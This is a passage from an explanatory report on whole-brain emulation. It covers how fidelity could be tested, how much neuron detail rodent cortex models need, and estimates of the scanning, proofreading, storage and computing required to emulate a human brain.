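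They propose that the builders first decide what the emulation should reproduce and choose tests for it. The builders would then look for the combination of features, such as the number of compartments per neuron or the precision of the arithmetic, that gives the highest fidelity within a budget. Some tests would compare neural activity, including firing rates, the intervals between spikes, synchrony and responses to stimulation. Others would compare skills such as planning, language and movement, and the person's own memories. The emulation should match the original's results, including weaknesses such as dyslexia, rather than aim for the highest score.

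The method could be applied, for example, to the simulation's time step. Halving the step usually doubles the computing needed, but steps that are too long can make neurons fire together artificially. The builders can shorten the step until this effect disappears, but that only confirms that the computer is solving the model's equations accurately. If the equations omit an important chemical signal, shorter steps won't correct the error, and the builders have to compare the model with the brain to find it.

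Psychological tests also have problems. Linssen and Koene note that people sometimes exaggerate or try to look good, although test designers can check for inconsistent answers. An emulated person might have a strong motive to appear to be a successful copy. Becoming an emulation could also change someone's personality and goals, so Linssen and Koene suggest testing immediately after the transfer. This would help separate copying errors from later changes but reveal little about how the emulation will behave after years in its new circumstances.

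They conclude that no standard set of tests exists, and that even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient to establish fidelity. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's main challenges. They call for testing behaviour in a body and responses to controlled perturbations, as well as predictions of activity. The sphinx suggests that any standard for behaviour in a body should require a control with shuffled or random wiring.

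| Test | What a pass makes unlikely | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic behaviour | The brain model loses information the behaviour needs | The whole brain model, if a trained layer compensates |
| Behaviour that disappears when the wiring is shuffled | The wiring is irrelevant to the behaviour | Connection strengths, missing chemical signals |
| Forecasts of unused recordings | Large errors in ordinary activity | The mechanism, the timing of spikes |
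| Perturbations | Wrong effects from the neurons tested | Untested combinations and internal states |
| New kinds of input | Dependence on shortcuts specific to the training data | Responses to inputs that differ even more |
| Long runs | Activity that dies away or grows out of control | Changes slower than the test |
| Psychological tests | Obvious loss of skills or memories | Behaviour in rare situations, deliberate faking |

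All of these tests measure whether the copy matches the original, so they cannot show that the original was trustworthy. A limited number of tests also cannot rule out rare failures. An emulation that passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. If it made 1,000 similar decisions a day, it could fail about three times a day. This limit applies only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations the emulation will face, and nobody can draw such a sample because no human has lived the kind of life it will have.

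## Rodent cortex: how much physical detail a model needs

The 2024 fly model predicted many feeding and grooming responses with a single kind of point neuron, which has no shape and no ion channels. Simplifying a mammal model in the same way would reduce the computing and greatly reduce the measurements needed. But the simplification is riskier in the cortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, where a typical neuron has thousands of synapses spread over a tree of dendrites. Several groups have modelled rat or mouse cortex with dendrites, and one group built the same network with and without them.

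### What a point neuron cannot do

A point neuron adds up its inputs regardless of where on the cell they arrive. Suppose a real cell has inputs a and b on one dendrite, and c and d on another. Two inputs that arrive together on one dendrite set off a local spike, which makes the cell fire, but two inputs on different dendrites do not. The cell therefore fires for the pairs ab and cd, but not for ac or bd.

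To copy this behaviour, a point neuron with threshold θ would need four weights that satisfy

w_a + w_b ≥ θ,  w_c + w_d ≥ θ

w_a + w_c < θ,  w_b + w_d < θ

By the first line, the four weights add up to at least 2θ, but by the second they add up to less than 2θ, so no set of weights can satisfy both. An artificial neural network with an extra layer can easily copy the cell. One unit detects a and b together, another detects c and d together, and a third fires if either of the first two fires.

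In 2021, Beniaguev, Segev and London found that an artificial network needed several layers to imitate a detailed compartmental model of one cortical neuron. This is evidence that a single cell can respond to its inputs in a complicated way, although the cell was itself a model. A model of the whole brain might still need less detail, because neurons in a working brain may rarely receive the combinations of inputs for which a dendrite does more than add them up, or the differences may average out over many cells.

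A modeller could also replace each neuron with a trained network of this kind. By Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction, the network would be a simulation of the neuron, because it matches the cell's output without modelling its ion channels. Someone would still have to measure the cell and build the detailed model to train the network. The network would also need retraining to reproduce the effect of a drug that blocks one type of channel, because it has no channels to block.

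### Blue Brain: measured cells, inferred wiring

The neuroscientist Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland with IBM in 2005. According to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, the project aimed to reconstruct a mouse's brain in a computer, in the conviction that modellers could begin without knowing all of the brain's wiring. They started with a neocortical column, a cylinder of cortex about a millimetre across that contains tens of thousands of neurons.

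In 2015 the project published a reconstruction of a small piece of the rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. Ramaswamy, Courcol and colleagues (2015) opened the data to other researchers, as described in *The neocortical microcircuit collaboration portal*. Each reconstructed microcircuit has about 31,000 neurons and 8 million connections, according to *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link*. The team measured the thickness of the cortex's layers and the density of cells in five animals, then built seven microcircuits for each animal and another seven from the averaged measurements.

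Nobody had mapped the connections, so the modellers gathered what experimenters knew about each type of neuron and let the virtual neurons connect in any of the ways that experiments had found. Among 31,000 neurons, about 960 million one-way connections are possible, and the software had to select about 0.8% of them. O'Reilly, Iavarone and colleagues (2017), in *26th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, defend this approach, writing that the project showed how sparse data can yield a dense map of a circuit and predict new experimental findings.

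Wiring of this kind can have the correct share of connections between two types of cell but connect the wrong individual cells. The project's researchers tested how much their biological rules mattered by building control networks of the same size and connection probability with some of the rules removed. If the reconstruction and the controls behave differently, the rules matter, but the comparison cannot show whether any rat has those particular connections. A model assembled from averages would also lack whatever a particular rat had learned, however detailed its simulated neurons were.

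The project's later models are much larger. Two papers published in *eLife* in January 2026 describe one with 4.2 million realistically shaped neurons in eight sub-regions of the cortex. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) covers its structure, and *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) covers its activity. Isbister and colleagues explain that the computing power required and the difficulty of setting the parameters had confined earlier models of this kind to small volumes of tissue.

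The new model generated predictions about how different layers and types of inhibitory neuron help to represent a stimulus. Isbister and colleagues have released their tools and a large part of the model so that others can test and improve it. Romani, Antonietti and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus*, extended the approach to CA1, a region involved in memory. These models are substantial but fall far short of the original goal. More than 20 years after the project began, the 2026 cortex model has 6% as many neurons as a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million.

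### One visual cortex, built twice

Blue Brain's models alone don't show whether the detail was necessary. Testing that requires removing the detail and leaving everything else unchanged. Billeh, Cai and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle did this in *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-Scale Models*, a preprint from October 2019. They describe two versions of a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. One uses compartmental neurons and the other point neurons.

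According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, every neuron in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same position and connections. Both versions cover a disc of cortex with a radius of 845 micrometres. In the detailed version, only the neurons within 400 micrometres of the centre are compartmental. Integrate-and-fire neurons surround them so that the detailed cells near the edge still receive signals from neighbours. A separate model of the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, turns any picture or film into input for the cortex.

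*Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations* reports 230,924 neurons in the point-neuron version. Each population is evenly spread, so the central part should contain about (400/845)², or 22%, of the neurons, which gives roughly 52,000 compartmental neurons in the detailed version.

Billeh and colleagues tuned the networks to match recordings from awake mice watching visual stimuli, then compared the two versions with the recordings and with each other. The versions performed similarly on the distribution of firing rates, which is how many neurons fire at each rate.

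This is the best direct evidence here that point neurons may be enough, at least for some purposes. But comparing distributions of firing rates is a weak test. If one neuron fires twice a second and another ten times a second in the first version, and they swap rates in the second, the distribution is identical even though both neurons behave differently. The distribution also doesn't capture the order and timing of spikes.

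Tuning makes the agreement even less informative. A point neuron with tuned weights can match a detailed neuron under the tuning conditions but behave differently under others, as the two model neurons in the crab section did when their input changed. A stronger test would silence the same cells in both versions and in a mouse, then compare the results.

The comparison also depends on what "detailed" means. The Allen Institute's *perisomatic single neurons* describes the institute's standard single-cell models, in which the dendrites have the measured shape of a real neuron but the ion channels are at the cell body. These dendrites can weaken and delay a signal on its way to the cell body, but they cannot produce the local spikes in the four-input example, which need channels in the dendrite itself. So even if such a model agrees with a point-neuron model, local dendritic spikes could still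 matter in the animal.

Simulating some measurements requires modelling a neuron's shape. An electrode in the fluid between cells picks up a local field potential, a voltage that arises because current enters a neuron at one place and leaves it at another. A point neuron has only one place, so it produces no such field without further assumptions. According to the Allen Institute's *Computational Modeling*, researchers there simulated these signals with their visual cortex model and needed to add feedback from a higher area of the cortex to match recordings from living mice more closely. That feedback came from outside the modelled tissue, so finer detail within each cell would not have supplied it.

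### A whole mouse cortex on a supercomputer

In November 2025, teams led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The university's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) gives its size as almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the simulation represents each neuron as a tree of hundreds of interacting compartments.

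The computer needed at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Arkhipov considers this fast, since very detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. It is still too slow for studying anything an animal takes days to learn, because simulating a week at that speed would occupy most of Fugaku for more than seven months.

*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists the speeds of several earlier simulations, which used much simpler neurons:

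| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat-sized network, C2 simulator | 58 million | About 460 billion | 65 seconds |
| Large network on the K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | About 2,480 seconds |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million, with dendrites | 26 billion | Up to 32 seconds |

The machines differ, so the times don't directly measure how much computing the detail requires. A fairer measure is node-seconds, the time multiplied by the number of nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine). The K computer simulation used 82,944 nodes. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives 145,728 for the Fugaku run. Each neuron therefore took about 0.11 node-seconds on the K computer and 0.52 on Fugaku, almost five times as much, even though Fugaku is the newer and faster machine.

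More processing power alone would not have removed the delay. Feng and colleagues estimate that the run performed 7.31 quadrillion operations a second, less than 2% of the 442 quadrillion that Fugaku can perform. A likely reason is that the processors had to wait for data. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the connections between processors as the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains.

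The simulation combines measurements with a good deal of invention. The neurons' properties came from the Allen Cell Types Database, and information about connections from the Allen Connectivity Atlas. But nobody has mapped every synapse in a mouse's brain, so the simulation's 26 billion synapses cannot be copied from any actual mouse.

The neurons are also less complete than "hundreds of compartments" suggests. Neulite's *Publication*, a page by the simulation software's developers, states that the run used model neurons with their main ion channels around the cell body. The compartments therefore mostly calculate how signals spread passively along the dendrites. The dendrites' shapes come from real cells, but a simplified artificial axon replaces each real one.

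To fit these cells, the Allen Institute adjusts the density of each channel until the model reproduces a real neuron's response to current steps of a single size. As the example in the crab section showed, a single input level can be too little to determine a neuron's properties. However, the modellers match the shape of the spikes as well as the firing rate, and they test each finished cell on stimuli they did not use for fitting. Those tests can reveal a bad fit, but they are run on an isolated cell and don't show how it behaves in a network.

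Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* lists further limits of the public version of the software. The software follows rules about which populations of neurons connect, then places each synapse at random on the receiving cell. It accepts only a constant current as outside input. The version on Fugaku may have differed, but random placement would matter to anyone who later added active dendrites. In the four-input example, random pairing would put a with b and c with d only one time in three, and a real cortical neuron has thousands of inputs to place.

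Arkhipov says the model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and a detailed representation of sensory input, and that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate. The university's announcement gives the simulation's size but reports no comparison with activity recorded from a mouse. Researchers could make a partial comparison, because Zanichelli and colleagues report that calcium imaging has recorded activity from about a million neurons in mouse cortex, roughly a tenth of the total.

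The mouse model simulates neurons in more detail than the fly model, but its wiring is made up, whereas the fly model's wiring comes from a real animal. The mouse model also covers only the cortex, which has about a seventh of the brain's neurons, so it would fail the minimum for a whole-brain emulation on both coverage and wiring. Its success is evidence that computers can handle this level of detail, and Arkhipov expects that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku. It doesn't show whether an emulation needs that detail, and a bigger simulation with invented wiring couldn't show that either.

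Zanichelli and colleagues propose working out which details a model can omit in small animals first, before anyone pays for a mammal project. Researchers would collect the wiring, key molecules and activity of the same individual worms, fish and flies. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) combines wiring and recorded activity for part of the mouse cortex. With such data, modellers could repeat the Allen Institute's comparison using measured connections instead of rules.

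### What one extra spike does

Even a model with every dendrite and channel in place would not follow its original moment by moment. Three connected neurons can already behave chaotically, and in the cortex each neuron influences thousands of others. The mouse cortex simulation has about 2,900 synapses per neuron. Suppose each leads to a different cell, and one extra spike raises each cell's chance of firing an additional spike by p. The expected number of additional spikes is then

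2,900 × p

This is more than one whenever p is larger than 1 in 2,900. Each additional spike can then cause more spikes, so an effect far too small to notice in any single cell can spread through the network. Inhibition keeps total activity from growing without limit, so usually the pattern of spikes changes rather than the total increasing.

In 2010, London and colleagues added a single spike to one neuron in rat cortex, estimated how many extra spikes followed, and concluded that the disturbance grows. A more recent experiment in mice, described in *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, used light to add spikes to one chosen neuron while the animal was awake and resting, and recorded the effect on many neighbouring cells at once. The surrounding network responded quickly and widely, and the response was excitatory on balance.

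More accurate measurement would do little to keep a copy in step. If a small initial difference d₀ between brain and model grows tenfold in every interval T, it reaches a noticeable size D after

t = T · log₁₀(D/d₀)

If T were a tenth of a second, a value chosen only for illustration, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately would keep the model in step with the original for only another 0.3 seconds. In practice, the starting error would be large because nobody can record the voltage of every neuron at the moment the copy begins.

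Models of the cortex show the same sensitivity. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* describes Izhikevich and Edelman's early reconstruction of the whole cortex, which had 22 basic types of neuron and produced brain waves and chaotic activity. The review lists the model's extreme sensitivity to its starting conditions as a shortcoming. This sensitivity makes results hard to repeat, but if real cortex is also sensitive, a model that always returned to the same course after a disturbance would be less faithful.

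An emulation can therefore aim only to produce the same range of responses as the original, with the same probabilities. This is stricter than matching the average response, because some neurons are very consistent.

Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from neurons in mice touching objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the neurons' spikes came in periods of a few milliseconds after a touch. The responses varied less from touch to touch than if spikes had occurred independently at random, as in a Poisson process, and the variation was often as small as possible.

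For example, a neuron might average half a spike per touch. In a Poisson process, the variance of the spike count equals its mean, 0.5. The smallest possible variance is 0.25, when the neuron fires once on half of the touches and not at all on the rest. A model neuron with the right average and Poisson variation would have twice the variance of the most consistent real one. Any cell that relied on receiving at most one spike per touch would sometimes receive two or three.

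The experiment in awake mice is another reason not to dismiss all variation as noise. The researchers could tell from the response where the extra spikes had begun, despite large fluctuations in the network's activity. A small disturbance can therefore carry information, which a model might lose if it replaced the cortex's fluctuations with random numbers of the same size.

Testers need many repetitions to compare distributions. They can touch a mouse's whisker thousands of times, run the model thousands of times from slightly different starting states, and check that the two sets of responses have the same average, spread and timing. But people make some of their most important decisions only once. If an emulation chose differently from the original, testers could not tell from that one human decision whether the emulation was wrong or the person might have made either choice.

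## The human brain: scanning, computing, cost and dates

The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and about 2,800 times the volume. To emulate it, researchers would have to map its wiring, work out how its neurons behave, and run the model on a computer. The computer is the easiest part, since a large data centre could probably hold the model today. Mapping the wiring would take far more microscopes and labour than any previous project, and nobody can measure what most of the neurons do in a living person.

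### Electron microscopy

Researchers have produced nearly all existing connectomes with electron microscopes. They stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes stand out. The stacked images form a three-dimensional picture made of voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that tracing them and resolving synapses requires voxels 10 to 20 nanometres across.

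These images show very little chemistry. They do not show which receptors a synapse has or how many ion channels of each type are in a membrane. In the crab's stomach circuit, such differences could have no visible effect until the water warmed up.

The fastest machines split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan in parallel, and can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in short bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate a long-run average of 100 to 200 million voxels a second, allowing for downtime and sample changes.

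X-rays can image much thicker pieces of tissue. An Asian-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE has reached one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, scanning a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take 2.3 years. Its target resolution of 300 nanometres is enough to locate cells and follow long-range connections, but too coarse to show individual synapses.

### Expansion microscopy

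An ordinary light microscope cannot distinguish two points closer than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy gets around this limit by embedding the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart evenly. A 16-fold expansion moves two points from 20 to 320 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them. A whole human brain expanded this much would fill about five cubic metres.

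The main advantage of light microscopy is that researchers can wash the tissue with antibodies that stick to chosen proteins and carry coloured dyes. In 2025, a team used a method called LICONN to trace neurons through a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex, about as accurately as with electron microscopy. The same images showed which synapses were excitatory and which were inhibitory. They also showed gap junctions, which electron microscopy usually misses.

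Antibodies reveal only the proteins researchers choose to look for. Another team labelled more than 20 proteins by staining and imaging the same specimen repeatedly. In his essay for Asimov Press, Max Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of molecular labels. If each round showed five proteins, 300 proteins would take 60 rounds, and the imaging time would grow accordingly.

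Neither kind of microscope records how a living neuron responds to its inputs.

### Molecular barcoding

Tracing goes wrong easily because each axon crosses so many images. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. If the software made an average of one mistake per 100,000 images, it would have a 39% chance of making at least one on that axon. On an axon running 10 centimetres across a human brain, it would make about 50 mistakes.

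Barcoding gives each neuron a chemical label, so software can recognise two pieces of the same cell without tracing the whole path between them. Researchers use viruses to deliver genes for a set of marker proteins to the neurons. Each neuron takes up a random selection of these genes and makes the corresponding proteins throughout its branches. After expanding the tissue, the researchers stain for each protein in turn and read off the combination in each neuron.

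The non-profit E11 Bio demonstrated a version with 18 proteins in about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus. It made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single-colour method, and it could match fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. With electron microscopy, a damaged or missing section can interrupt the tracing of every axon that passes through it.

The number of labels limits how far this can scale. If each protein is either present or absent, b proteins give 2^b combinations. Suppose a neuron connects to k others and all combinations are equally likely. The chance that it shares its barcode with one of them is then about

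k / 2^b

Eighteen proteins give 262,144 combinations. A neuron with 4,000 partners would have a 1.5% chance of sharing its combination with one of them, and about 1.3 billion neurons in a human brain would have such a match. With 25 proteins, the number falls to about 10 million, as Zanichelli and colleagues also report. Software could resolve many of these matches from the neurons' positions.

Delivery is a harder problem. One of the better viruses injected into the blood reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells, and the proteins spread unevenly within each neuron, so the far end of an axon may appear to carry a different code from the cell body. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so barcoding could not help with a brain donated after death unless the donor had already received gene therapy throughout the brain.

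### How much researchers have mapped

The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, which surgeons removed from a woman with epilepsy. Zanichelli and colleagues give its share of the brain as 0.00007% in one place and 0.000001% in another. The whole brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the share is about 0.00008%. The first figure is therefore about right, and the second is about 80 times too small.

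Even that sample is mostly unchecked. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, but the original release included only 104 proofread cells.

The largest mouse sample is also about one cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons, and by January 2025 people had proofread about 1,700 of their axons. Current American projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. One of them, led from Harvard, appears to have been affected by changes to government research funding in early 2025, although the technical work seems to be continuing.

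### How long a human scan would take

At 10 nanometres, one cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels, so the human brain contains 1.2 × 10²¹. A 91-beam electron microscope averaging 200 million voxels a second would need

1.2 × 10²¹ / (2 × 10⁸) = 6 × 10¹² seconds

This is about 190,000 years of work for one microscope, or one year for 190,000 of them. At 100 million voxels a second, the time doubles. Using 20-nanometre voxels instead of 10-nanometre ones cuts the time to an eighth, because each voxel is twice as long in all three directions. The total therefore depends heavily on how fine the images must be, which nobody has settled.

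The LICONN team took 6.5 hours to image 0.001 cubic millimetres with a standard light microscope that was not built for speed. At that rate, imaging a human brain would take about 890,000 microscope-years. Another microscope, ExA-SPIM, collects voxels about 56 times as fast and costs $175,000 to $250,000. Combining its speed with LICONN's resolution would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years, but engineers have not done this, and ExA-SPIM's present images are far too coarse for tracing every neuron.

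### Why the cost estimates differ so much

Published and implied costs for mapping a human brain range from a few billion dollars to tens of trillions. The lowest figures cover only microscopes, sometimes ones that do not exist yet, while the highest are based on people correcting the tracing by hand.

| What the money buys | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light microscopes as fast as ExA-SPIM and as sharp as LICONN, for a one-year scan | 16,000 × $175,000 to $250,000 | $3 billion to $4 billion |
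| Electron microscopes at the lowest price, for a one-year scan | 190,000 × $0.5 million | $95 billion |
| Electron microscopes at the highest price, for a one-year scan | 190,000 × $10 million | $1.9 trillion |
| Electron imaging, scaled up from a mouse estimate | 2,800 × $200 million to $300 million | $560 billion to $840 billion |
| Manual proofreading, scaled up from a mouse estimate | 2,800 × $7 billion to $21 billion | $20 trillion to $59 trillion |

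The mouse estimates come from a 2023 Wellcome Trust report, as summarised by Asimov Press. Multiplying them by 2,800 assumes that costs rise in proportion to volume. This is reasonable for imaging but less so for proofreading, whose cost depends on the number of neurons and the complexity of their branches. Multiplying by the ratio of human to mouse neurons instead gives $9 trillion to $26 trillion.

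Spreading the scan over several years would reduce the number of microscopes needed. If each electron microscope lasted five years, 38,000 would be enough. At the lowest price they would cost $19 billion, plus about as much again for maintenance. The $4 billion figure for light microscopes leaves out staff, chemicals, buildings and any extra rounds of staining.

Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, and each one after that tens of billions. He assumes that software will have taken over nearly all the proofreading. He gets the figure by multiplying the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000, which is close to the ratio of human to mouse neurons. But imaging costs depend on volume, and scaling by the ratio of brain volumes would give nearly three times as much.

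### Proofreading

In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. For the whole brain, that comes to

3.5 hours × 86 billion = 301 billion hours

That is a year's work for about 150 million people. At $10 an hour, the rate Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders, it would cost $3 trillion.

This is much less than $20 trillion to $59 trillion, probably because the human sample was a slab only 170 micrometres thick. Most axons leave a slab that thin after a short distance, so less of each neuron needs checking. By contrast, correcting the local axon of one large mouse neuron takes about 40 hours. If every human neuron took that long, the cost would be $34 trillion. But 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells are small and should take less time. The manual cost could lie anywhere in this range, and even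 the lowest figure is more than anyone would pay.

PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google Research released in 2025, is the best evidence that the cost can fall. It proposes ways of joining the fragments of a neuron, then scores whether the result is shaped like a real cell. Its developers report that it lets a proofreader get through 84 times as much tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that others still have to confirm the result on different datasets.

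An 84-fold saving would cut the Wellcome Trust's mouse estimate to between $83 million and $250 million, which a large research programme could afford. The scaled-up human estimate would still be $240 billion to $700 billion. According to Asimov Press, the price per neuron has to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human for a whole connectome to cost about $1 billion. Proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. An 84-fold saving would reduce that to about $12, which is close to the mouse target but more than 1,000 times the human one.

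Barcoding could close more of the gap by correcting mistakes that can't be fixed from greyscale images alone. Each barcode protein needs its own staining and imaging, so barcoding saves money only if these extra rounds cost less than the proofreading they replace. It has not been tested on anything close to a whole brain.

### Storing the scan

At two bytes per voxel, the raw images of one human brain would fill 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 × 10²¹ bytes). Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the world's digital storage in 2025. Existing software can shrink electron microscope images by up to 128 times without spoiling the tracing, which would leave about 19 exabytes (19 million terabytes), an amount the largest technology companies could store.

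The finished wiring diagram would be far smaller than the raw images. The neocortex alone has an estimated 164 trillion synapses, and storing each in 16 bytes would take 2.6 petabytes, about a millionth of the space the images need. Deleting the images would save a lot of money, but researchers do not yet know which details an emulation needs, and the scan destroys the brain. If they later found that some small structure inside the synapse mattered, they could not rescan the brain to recover it.

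### Processing and memory

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulated mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million arithmetic operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The low figures are presumably for point neurons and the high ones for neurons with five compartments. Multiplying by the human brain's 86 billion neurons gives rough totals for simulating it in real time. The last two rows convert these totals into numbers of H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip that has 80 gigabytes of memory and performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second.

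| Human brain in real time | Point neurons | Five-compartment neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 26 quadrillion | 344 quadrillion |
| Memory | 1.3 petabytes | 2.6 petabytes |
| H100s for the operations | About 390 | About 5,100 |
| H100s for the memory | About 16,000 | About 32,000 |

Memory therefore determines the size of the machine. Asimov Press estimates a similar number of chips, 20,000, and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. But it puts the processing at about 10 quintillion operations a second, 29 times the higher figure in the table and nearly 400 times the lower one.

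The likely reason is that the table counts only the work of updating neurons. Suppose the program also updates every synapse each tenth of a millisecond, using eight operations. The synapses of the neocortex alone would then need

164 trillion × 8 × 10,000 = 13 quintillion operations per second

Nearly all of these updates would be wasted. Human cortical neurons at rest typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second, so most synapses are idle at any given moment. A program can instead update each synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating how much it has changed since the last update. If this takes 100 operations and neurons fire once a second, the total falls by a factor of 800, to 16 quadrillion operations a second. Careful estimates of processing can therefore differ by a factor of hundreds because they assume different programs.

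The same trick does not save memory, because the computer has to store idle synapses too. A machine with 40,000 H100s would have about 20 bytes for each of the 164 trillion synapses, and one with 10,000 would have just under five. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes, which leaves almost no room for the strength of the synapse. Efficient indexing can shorten these identifiers, but an estimate as low as 10,000 H100s depends on deleting many of the weaker synapses or compressing them heavily. Nobody has shown that a brain model would behave the same way afterwards.

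Learning would raise the memory requirement further, roughly doubling it if each synapse needed another 16 bytes to track its recent activity. Newer chips have more memory, however. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so about 9,000 of them could hold the five-compartment model without learning.

Having enough chips does not guarantee real-time speed either, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

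### Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

Researchers at Fudan University in China have run a network of 86 billion point neurons, called the Digital Twin Brain, on 14,012 graphics chips. Each neuron is an integrate-and-fire model with four types of receptor. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. At the slowest speed, simulating one day would take about four months.

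The wiring came from brain scans of one of the researchers. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) gave the density of neurons in cubes three millimetres wide, and a related method estimated how strongly the cubes were connected. Each cube contained about two million neurons on average. The scans cannot show which of them connect to which, so the program assigned individual connections according to probabilities.

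The network also has too few connections. Its 47.8 trillion synapses average about 560 per neuron and are less than a third of the estimated number in the neocortex alone. This is partly why it fitted into roughly 220 terabytes of memory.

To set the remaining parameters, the team first fitted a smaller network of 200 million neurons, then adjusted the full one to match recordings from functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The simulated signal correlated with the recorded one at more than 0.98 in the regions that received the input and at 0.75 across the cortex. After further training, the model's predictions of how people would rate emotional pictures correlated with their actual ratings at 0.66.

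These are respectable results for predicting brain scans, but they provide almost no information about individual neurons. Swapping the connections of two neurons in the same cube would hardly change the blood-oxygen signal. On the scales that Zanichelli and colleagues use, the network passes on neuron count and timing, but it lacks the accurate connectome that even a minimal emulation requires.

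The same is true of an earlier simulation by Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues, who modelled a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons on the K computer. They used anatomical studies to place the cells and set the probability of each kind of connection. The model reproduced a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene, and its main output cells fired 50 to 80 times a second, within the range seen in animals. It ran 578 times slower than real time. Both projects show that computers can handle networks this large, which was their main purpose.

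### Why activity is harder to measure than wiring

Researchers can preserve a brain and scan it after they have built more microscopes, but they have to record its activity while it is alive and working. Almost none of the recording methods used in small animals are available in humans.

Imaging the activity of single neurons requires genetic changes that make them glow, and light scatters too much in tissue to show individual cells more than 1 to 1.5 millimetres deep. Electrodes can go deeper but damage the tissue they pass through. During brain operations, surgeons have used a single fine probe to record up to about 100 neurons at once, or roughly one in a billion of the brain's neurons, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

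The best mouse recordings sample a million neurons twice a second, giving two million readings a second. Asimov Press calculates that sampling every human neuron 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion readings a second, or 8.6 million times as many. Recording rates have risen about 1,000-fold in 40 years. At the same pace, closing the gap would take another 90 years, even if the mouse methods worked in people and met no physical limit.

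Perturbation tests are not feasible either. Doctors can stimulate regions of a living human brain with magnetic pulses or implanted electrodes, but each pulse affects many neurons, so nobody could repeat for a human emulation the experiment that exposed the errors in the worm's wiring-based model.

In a 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering*, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues use this limit to grade brain models on a proposed "measurement-defined emulation scale". According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, the scale judges how faithful a model can be by how fine the measurements behind it are, how much of the brain they cover, and whether researchers can keep updating them. The number of simulated neurons does not determine the grade.

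On this view, adding neurons to the Fudan network would not make it a better copy, because the brain scans it is based on would be no more detailed. The review recommends combining detailed electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and whole-brain MRI of the individual. This is a practical way to build useful medical models, but it would still fill in most of a person's synapses from averages, as the Blue Brain models did for the rat.

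Zanichelli and colleagues instead propose that researchers record neural activity in individual worms, fish and flies, map the neurons of the same animals, and learn from both how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. The researchers would then test the resulting rules in parts of the mouse brain and apply them to a human scan. They could also test the rules on human tissue removed during surgery, since they can keep slices of it alive and measure single cells.

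Schons calls the idea speculative and surprisingly little explored, and the rules may not carry over even from one mammal to another. One comparison found that neurons in macaque cortex receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than the corresponding neurons in mice. A rule fitted to mice might therefore give human neurons the wrong strength of input, and the error would be hard to notice without recordings from the human brain.

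### When a human emulation might arrive

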